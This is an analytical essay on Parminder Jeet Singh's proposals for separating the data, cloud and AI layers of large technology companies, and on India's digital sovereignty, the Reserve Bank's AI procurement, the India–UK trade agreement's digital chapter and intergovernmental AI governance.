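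In the consumer layer, taxi companies, hospitals and shops would choose among several suppliers of AI. A regulator might also stop a company like Uber from using its data to move into another sector. Singh's proposal assumes that AI reaches the public through such businesses, which was mostly true in 2020, but Alphabet's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT now answer people directly. His rule would bar a developer from offering patients a chatbot that gives medical advice if the chatbot counts as a health service. Otherwise, the developer could use it to enter almost any sector.

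Singh wants a separate digital regulator with its own law. Competition authorities have strong legal powers but limited technical knowledge, while technology agencies understand standards and interfaces but rely largely on voluntary compliance. The new body would combine both kinds of expertise and work with the existing agencies. It would have to decide which layers to separate in each sector, preferably before a monopoly forms. This would require forecasts about fast-changing markets, and companies would have an incentive to dispute them.

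### Computing power and the benefits of integration

Singh ranks data first among the inputs to AI and computing power second. OpenAI and Anthropic are difficult cases for this ranking because neither had a search engine, a shopping site or a taxi app when it built its first leading models, but both needed enormous sums for computing. Ramzanali puts Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at nearly $14 billion and Amazon's in Anthropic at $8 billion. By 2025 Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet operated about six in ten of the world's AI data centres.

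Singh anticipated part of this. He noted that OpenAI had already accepted a billion dollars from Microsoft, some of it in cloud services, and that the computing used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. He also warned that open data would eventually benefit the largest companies most, because their lead in AI and computing would keep newcomers out. By his reasoning, a government that opened only the data layer could strengthen the companies whose power it meant to reduce.

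In *Beyond Big Tech*, a white paper from civil society groups, Westby, Godfrey, O'Carroll and colleagues (2024) list data, computing power, talent and money as large companies' advantages in AI. They also cite the digital rights expert Michael Veale, who cautions that large datasets contribute less to power than people often suppose.

Data probably matters more for some tasks than for others. A company with enough money can rent computers and train a general language model on text that many others could also collect. But a minibus company without trip records can't work out how many people travel between two Bangalore neighbourhoods at eight in the morning, however much computing power it has. Singh's theory therefore explains power over a particular sector better than it explains the lead in general-purpose AI, where control of the cloud seems to matter more. Cloud neutrality would only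 partly help there, because it would give a small developer the same terms as a large one but not the money to pay for the computing.

Integrated companies also do some things better. Ramzanali points out that Alphabet's, Amazon's and Microsoft's other businesses are reliable large customers for their cloud divisions, which helps those divisions grow. Cloud profits in turn help the owners finance AI. Amazon's cloud division, for example, earns about 60% of the company's operating income. A driverless taxi company that both develops the AI and runs the cars can learn from every mistake without negotiating for the data.

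Singh himself credits much of China's digital success to rapid feedback between live services and technology. Chinese companies started with services at home and developed their technology as those services grew. Strict separation would deny an Indian company the same route unless the regulator exempted it while it was small. The scheme allows such an exemption, but the regulator would then have to break up successful domestic companies after they had become harder to challenge.

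Singh accepts that separation may reduce efficiency somewhat, but argues that the gains from integration may not last if monopoly stifles competition and innovation. He also argues that digital intelligence is so productive that a society can accept a smaller gain to avoid concentrated power. He does not estimate the loss or the benefit, and leaves the choice to politics.

### Regulators, courts and newer proposals

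The EU's Digital Markets Act sets duties in advance for "gatekeepers", very large platforms that other businesses need to reach their customers. Most of these are behavioural. The requirement to give business users access to their data comes closest to Singh's scheme, because he regards compulsory data sharing as partly structural.

The Act may soon apply to cloud services. In June 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers, although neither met the usual numerical thresholds. According to the Chinese news outlet 钛媒体's *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人* (2026), the Commission cited the high cost of switching and AI tools that now determine which cloud a business buys. Singh had described the same tactic six years earlier.

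Stan (2026), in *The EU is about to declare AWS and Azure gatekeepers*, expected designation to bring duties on interoperability (making different services work together) and limits on lock-in. The companies would have six months to comply but would not have to sell anything. In October, Dobler (2026) reported in *EU-Kommission will AWS und Azure im November zu Gatekeepern erklären* that the Commission planned to designate them in November.

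American courts have considered breaking up Google. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that it had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. In September 2025 he declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he banned exclusive distribution contracts and ordered the company to share some search data with competitors. The order opens part of Singh's data layer but leaves data, cloud, AI and consumer services under one owner. Regulators have had more success undoing recent mergers. Westby and colleagues report that Britain's competition authority made Meta, the owner of Facebook, sell the image library Giphy in 2022.

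In India, a government committee published a draft Digital Competition Bill in March 2024, but parliament had not passed it by the end of 2025. Like the European Act, the bill would set rules of conduct in advance for the largest digital companies. Singh would probably welcome the early intervention, but he expects this kind of remedy to fail.

Academic proposals come closer to Singh's scheme. Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, has drafted American legislation that would split the business at one point, while Singh would split it at three. A company that owns a cloud service renting out computing power and development tools could not also own AI models, applications or software that depend on that service. After a sale, the two companies could not share staff or board members. Ramzanali's precedents include a 1906 law that kept railways from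 owning coal mines. He would also add neutrality rules and make it easier for customers to move their data.

A single line of this kind is easier to enforce than Singh's data layer, because a regulator can find out who owns a company far more easily than how it uses copied data. It also applies to a concentrated market. Ramzanali puts Amazon's share of global cloud revenue at 31%, Microsoft's at 24% and Alphabet's at 11%. He dates these figures to late 2024, but the market report he cites appeared in February 2024, so they probably describe 2023. The three companies' combined share of 66% is close to that of the three largest US broadband providers (68%) or airlines (63%). Market share alone therefore does not justify a break-up, and Ramzanali relies more on the conflicts of interest that arise when a supplier competes with its customers.

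The draft law exempts companies that use their data centres only for themselves. Meta, which builds data centres for its own AI, could stay integrated, and other wealthy developers might copy it to avoid the rule. Ramzanali would also ban the free cloud credits that providers give to start-ups. The credits tie start-ups to one provider when they are making long-term choices, but they also help some start-ups afford computing.

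Westby and colleagues include Singh's separation of data, cloud and intelligence among several "promising proposals" for breaking up large companies. They list him among the experts who contributed to their white paper, so the endorsement is not independent. They do not expect break-ups to solve everything, and would combine them with interoperability, taxes on dominant companies and public investment in digital infrastructure. New competitors need money for computing as well as access to the market, and the public investment would address the computing costs, which separation does not.

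Developing countries, whose governments Singh most wants to help, would also depend on American or European authorities for the most far-reaching parts of his plan. India can set conditions for Google's business there, and could require local data managers or bar Waymo from running taxis. But it could hardly force Alphabet, an American company, to sell its worldwide cloud business.

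## National AI, trade agreements and intergovernmental rules

India can try to depend less on companies like Alphabet, even though it can't make Alphabet sell its cloud business. Singh, whose main concern is domestic industry, treats reducing this dependence as a matter of digital sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to govern the data, software and AI on which its economy and state depend. York and Galperin (2026) note in *Digital Sovereignty* that European officials also use the term in debates about cloud services and semiconductors, while governments in poorer regions use it to argue for more control over data and communications.

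### Digital non-alignment

During the Cold War, non-aligned countries joined neither the American nor the Soviet bloc. Singh (2019) adapted this idea in *India Should Aim for a Digital Nonalignment*, after the United States blacklisted the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. He expected American and Chinese suppliers each to build an integrated system, from chips and network equipment to software and AI. Every other country would then have to pick one of the two as its main supplier, and leaving that supplier would get harder each year.

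To avoid that choice, Singh wants "open digital value chains", in which a buyer can combine one company's chips with another's network and a third's AI. Governments would keep the chains open through common technical standards, competition law and compulsory data sharing. Non-aligned countries, preferably including European ones, would cooperate on this. India would also need its own companies at most stages. Otherwise, he warns, it will keep only the physical work, while a company like Uber takes 25% of every fare without needing to be in the country. India could still use foreign suppliers, but would bargain with them from a stronger position.

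Singh suggests that India could later export digital services that leave data in the customers' own countries and help build up industry there. These services might be less polished at first, and he asks whether it would matter if a city took two years rather than one to organise its food business digitally. By his own theory it could matter a great deal, because an early lead in data tends to grow, so the slower service would probably need protection to survive.

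Data localisation, a legal requirement to store or process data inside the country it comes from, could offer some of that protection. Singh thinks the local origin of most Indian data gives the country a basis for claiming legal ownership and directing the data to domestic industry. Local storage makes that claim easier to enforce, because an Indian court can enforce an order over a server in Mumbai more easily than over one in Virginia. But storing data locally doesn't give anyone else access to it. India's central bank requires payment companies to keep Indian payment data in the country, and an American company can comply without sharing its records. Localisation therefore helps Singh's programme only alongside a law on community rights or data sharing.

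Local storage also carries physical risks. Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* reports that drone strikes hit Amazon's data centres in West Asia in March 2026, after which airports came to a halt and a stock market closed. Some governments have responded with data embassies, which are servers in another country that stay under the home country's law. A strict localisation rule would forbid keeping the only backup abroad, but a rule that required just one copy at home would allow it.

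Another recent case fits Singh's theory less well. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft holds a large stake, after the EU sanctioned the refiner. Microsoft restored them after Nayara went to court. Samvada World's *India's Quest for Digital Sovereignty* concludes, much as Singh would, that India needs a policy of digital industrialisation. But his 2017 plan left software and most cloud computing to the global market. Those were the services Nayara lost, including its email, and ownership of Indian data would not have kept them running.

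### The Reserve Bank's AI contract

Singh has also applied the argument to the government's own use of AI. In *An 'Atmanirbhar' AI Will Benefit India. Here's Why* (*atmanirbhar* means self-reliant), a Hindustan Times column that IT for Change lists among his 2023 writings, he uses the example of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank. The RBI supervises thousands of financial institutions and wanted AI to help it spot problems in their records. It shortlisted seven foreign companies, and Singh expected one of them to develop the system and probably run it.

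The column describes several dangers. The supplier would continuously receive sensitive financial data, and contracts mostly restrict only the removal of personal data. Anonymised records would still reveal patterns that a foreign investor or hostile government could use, such as which kinds of lender are running short of cash. An AI model trained partly on foreign data might also misjudge Indian finance. Once the bank's supervisors relied on the system, they would find it very hard to switch off, even if they discovered faults.

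The column proposes that the Reserve Bank of India should keep enough skilled staff to control the system, and should divide the work among several outside consultants. One contractor might clean the data, another build the model and a third test it, while the bank's own staff held the records and decided who could see which ones. The column cites the European Central Bank (ECB), which set up a standing roster of European and foreign companies and chose among them according to how sensitive each task was. The ECB also picked a European non-profit to supply ideas and contacts with local start-ups.

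Internet Policy Review's *Is procurement the missing piece of the digital sovereignty puzzle?* supports the emphasis on contracts. For instance, countries that bought Huawei equipment for 4G networks became dependent on Chinese technology when they moved to 5G, a dependence they had chosen when they signed the first contract. The article also describes how Brazil ended its reliance on Visa and Mastercard for digital payments by introducing Pix, a public payment system.

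The column is weaker on why the supplier's nationality should matter so much. It cites some foreign central banks' use of Indian companies for the same kind of work as proof that India has the skills. If those banks can use an Indian supplier safely, the RBI can presumably use a foreign one under similar controls. An Indian contractor could also leak or exploit the data, though Indian courts could punish it more easily. In-house control deals with both risks, so it seems the better half of the remedy. It also has drawbacks, since the bank would have to compete with private companies for AI engineers, and several contractors can each blame the others when a model misses a failing lender.

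### Policy and technology in China's success

India's prospects of building its own AI depend partly on why China succeeded. In 2017, Singh credited much of China's success to policies such as market protection and public investment, which other governments can copy at least in part. If China succeeded mainly because of its engineers, capital and huge market, other governments have less to copy.

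India has tried a few of these policies on a small scale. In 2020 it banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps. Indian short-video apps grew quickly for a while, but the American apps Instagram and YouTube, which remained available, took much of the audience. Government bodies also promoted Koo, an Indian alternative to Twitter. According to Tech Policy Press' *India's Search for Digital Sovereignty*, Koo never replaced Twitter as a centre of political discussion and suspended operations in mid-2024. These episodes don't refute Singh, who wanted data infrastructure and industrial policy as well as protection, but they do suggest that official encouragement isn't enough when users can stay on the platforms their contacts use.

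India's public payment system, the Unified Payments Interface, is a closer test. It lets customers of any bank pay each other through any approved app, and Indians use it for billions of payments a month. This public infrastructure made payments cheap and open, as Singh predicted, but two foreign-owned apps, Google Pay and Walmart's PhonePe, handle most of the traffic.

China's AI developers are mixed evidence for the effect of state policy. DeepSeek, whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, grew out of a private hedge fund rather than a state programme. It could draw on a large supply of engineers from Chinese universities, which owes a lot to policy, but it trained its models on American chips. American export controls have since shown how much this dependence matters, because a government cannot produce advanced chips by decree, the way it can protect a market. Policy probably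 explains the existence of China's large digital companies better than the quality of their models.

India now uses a mix of domestic, American and Chinese AI. The government approved the IndiaAI Mission in 2024, with a budget of about 10,000 crore rupees (roughly $1.2 billion) for computing, data and start-ups, and in 2025 it chose the Bangalore company Sarvam AI to build a large language model in India. That October, Google announced it would spend $15 billion over five years on an AI centre in the city of Visakhapatnam. Indian developers can also download Chinese models and run them on their own machines. Singh feared in 2019 that India would have to choose between the superpowers, but so far it has not had to.

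Downloadable models address some of the concerns in Singh's 2023 column. If the RBI ran one on its own computers, no supplier would see its data or be able to switch the system off. The bank would still depend on foreign training data and on a foreign company's decision to publish the next version. It would also need chips, which India mostly imports. Still, adapting a downloaded model costs far less than training one from scratch and would give the in-house team that Singh recommends something to work on.

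The column also called for strong AI governance, on which the government has moved more slowly. Vipra (2025), in *Towards AI sovereignty*, recalls that in April 2023 the IT ministry told parliament it had no plans to regulate AI and wanted the sector to grow. Vipra, who wrote the 2019 paper on economic rights with Singh, finds good, bad and ugly elements in India's AI policy. A competition to build an Indian web browser shows why domestic origin is a poor substitute for oversight. The ministry launched it in August 2023, and Tech Policy Press reports that the browsers had to trust an Indian authority that certifies websites as genuine. Google and Microsoft had revoked that authority's certificates in 2014, after it issued unauthorised ones for Google's sites.

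### E-commerce rules and the India–UK agreement

Trade agreements can rule out these policies before a country has tried them. Singh therefore advised countries in 2017 to stay out of e-commerce treaties until they had settled who owns data. A country that promised to let data flow freely would find it hard to require local storage later, and one that promised never to ask for source code would limit what its regulators could inspect. Such promises are harder to undo than a domestic law because changing a treaty requires the other side's consent.

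India has long behaved much as Singh recommends. Kugler, in *The Great Disconnect in India's Digital Trade Policy*, calls it "the consistent objector" on digital trade at the World Trade Organization (WTO) and thinks this harms its interests as a major exporter of IT services and skilled workers. Indians accounted for 74.5% of petitions for the American H-1B work visa in the 2019 fiscal year. This shows how much India's IT industry depends on access to foreign markets. It is weaker evidence about India's interests in data rules, since a country can seek visas for its engineers and still refuse to guarantee free data flows.

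American policy has since moved towards Singh's position. In 2023 the United States withdrew its support for rules on free data flows and against localisation in the WTO's e-commerce talks, and signalled that it was reconsidering its stance on source code. Jain, in *India-UK Trade Deal Sets a New Benchmark for India's Digital Trade*, describes this shift but adds that Washington still objects to India's own localisation rules, including those for payment data. A country that had waited would have avoided commitments that the United States, their main sponsor, later doubted. But India still has no law on who owns non-personal data, so waiting "until ownership is settled" could keep it out of the talks indefinitely.

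India signed the Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA) with Britain on 24 July 2025, and it came into force on 15 July 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India–UK CETA Comes into Effect* (2026). By Jain's count, only two of the 21 trade agreements India had signed before CETA had a digital chapter, those with Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and both chapters were narrow or non-binding. CETA's digital chapter is Chapter 12.

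Rural Voice's *India-UK CETA* reports that India agreed to open data held by public institutions to "interested stakeholders", with no limits on copying or commercial use. It quotes Singh calling this "an extraordinary surrender of our data sovereignty". He considers such data critical to national security and economic competitiveness. The article's criticism of the source-code clause comes from Sadhana Sanjay of IT for Change, who objects that it covers all digital imports, not just mass-market software.

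The UK government's *UK-India CETA Chapter 12* (2025) confirms Sanjay's account of the basic rule, that neither country can make software owners transfer or disclose source code. Jain calls this India's first such commitment and a reversal of its 2019 draft e-commerce policy, which would have kept the option of demanding code, partly to obtain technology.

The rule has exceptions. According to India's Ministry of Commerce and Industry's *Synopsis of Key Chapters of India-UK Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA)* (2025), the agreement incorporates the WTO's general exceptions and lets each side protect essential security interests, including critical public infrastructure. India could therefore probably defend a demand to inspect software that runs its power grid. A demand to inspect an ordinary lending app would be harder to defend, because under the WTO's exceptions a government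 must usually show that a measure is necessary for an aim such as protecting privacy or preventing fraud. For AI, a regulator can often learn more by testing the finished system than by inspecting its source code, because a model's behaviour depends mostly on its training data and the numerical weights it learned.

The charge about government data seems overstated. "Open government data" usually means data that a government has already decided to publish, and the equivalent clause in the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada applies only to such data. The Indian ministry likewise describes "enabling provisions" on open data, which do not seem to require India to open every public database. On this reading, India can still keep defence or tax records closed, so the risk to national security is small.

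Singh's economic objection is stronger. If India published its soil, pest and crop-price records to help local start-ups, a British agricultural company could use them too, and a company with more computing power might gain more from them. Singh gave the same warning about open data in 2020. India could keep some advantage for its own companies by licensing the records instead of publishing them, but it would lose much of the benefit of openness.

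The agreement does not affect other parts of his programme. Both governments describe cross-border data flows and data localisation as matters for later negotiation. India's current rules stay in place, but once it makes commitments on these matters to another partner, such as the United States or the European Union, Britain can seek negotiations on similar ones. India also kept its right to favour small businesses and the class of suppliers with the most local content in government contracts, and it excluded the electronics and IT ministry from the procurement chapter. A ministry could therefore still choose an Indian company to build its AI.

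Defenders of the chapter think the benefits of firm rules outweigh the drawbacks. Mukherjee (2025), in *India-UK CETA*, welcomes the replacement of promises to "endeavour" with binding duties, and expects paperless trade and technology exports to benefit. Sharan and Garg (2025), in *The India-UK free trade pact*, think India has begun to help shape digital rules instead of reacting to them. India's success in obtaining a digital chapter without a binding promise on data flows supports their view. However, India also accepted a rule on source code that Britain and others had long favoured, while the United States was having doubts about it.

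### Who should make global rules

Bilateral deals favour the larger economy, so Singh prefers intergovernmental governance that includes all governments. Under this model, states make the rules, usually through the UN or a treaty, and consult others. The main alternative is multistakeholder governance, in which companies, technical bodies and civil society take part alongside governments. Much of the internet's technical management works this way.

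Singh accepts consultation but objects to giving companies an equal role in public policy decisions. A bank may advise on banking law, but nobody expects parliament to need its consent. If Google and Amazon sit as equals in a body that decides by consensus, they can block rules on their own business. Singh helped found the Just Net Coalition, according to Bot Populi, a website on digital justice. The coalition's declaration, adopted in Delhi in 2014, reserves public policy decisions for those who legitimately represent the people.

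In 2011, India proposed a Committee for Internet-Related Policies to the UN General Assembly. It would have had fifty member governments and advisory groups for business, civil society and technical experts. The committee would have developed international policies and arranged treaty negotiations. Singh defended the plan in The Hindu the next year. He pointed out that the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, already had a committee in which governments made digital policy after consulting others. He saw a double standard in the objections to a similar committee that included poorer countries.

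That comparison is a good answer to objections to intergovernmental policy as such, but not to the fear of censorship, because the UN includes many governments that silence their critics. Even elected governments use digital control against their own people. Arora and Manohar (2025) argue that writers on digital colonialism concentrate on foreign companies, and that the Indian state also helps perpetuate colonial forms of control through surveillance, censorship and internet shutdowns. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) raises similar concerns about AI surveillance of minorities in India. Singh's principle gives decisions to governments because they represent the public, so it is weakest where governments are unrepresentative.

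The other common objection to intergovernmental rules is that negotiations end in deadlock. In 2005, a UN summit in Tunis called for "enhanced cooperation" so that governments could deal with international internet policy on an equal footing. Two working groups later tried to agree on what this required, and Singh took part in that work. Neither group agreed on recommendations, and the second finished in 2018. By then, India itself had declared its support for the multistakeholder model.

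States can still agree on a digital treaty when they want one. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a convention on cybercrime, although digital rights groups objected that it would help governments spy on their citizens. But governments may agree most readily on powers for themselves. A treaty on Singh's subjects, such as data sharing or the structure of large companies, would require the United States and China to restrain some of their most valuable businesses.

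The UN's new arrangements for AI avoid that conflict. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts assess evidence but don't prescribe policy, and the dialogue is due to meet in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Every member state has a place in the dialogue, which meets one of Singh's demands, but companies and civil society also take part, and the dialogue cannot make binding rules. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

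India had another opportunity when it hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The commitments in the summit's declaration are voluntary, and Sinha (2026), in *New Delhi AI declaration faces questions on digital divide, surveillance, corporate control*, doubts how much the declaration achieved. BehanBox's *We need to remove the halo around AI* (2026) observes that companies and officials spoke of AI as a public good, but evidence, specifics and the affected communities were missing. The AI Now Institute (2026), a research group critical of the industry, had warned a month earlier that voluntary regimes can create "the illusion of progress" while companies carry on as before.

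Singh could take the summit as support for his view that governments must be able to bind companies. It is much less clear that a UN body could do this while the United States refuses. The smaller coalition in his 2019 column looks more practical. India, Brazil and some European countries could agree on common technical standards and conditions for access to their markets without waiting for either superpower, though they would first have to settle their differences over data flows and source code.
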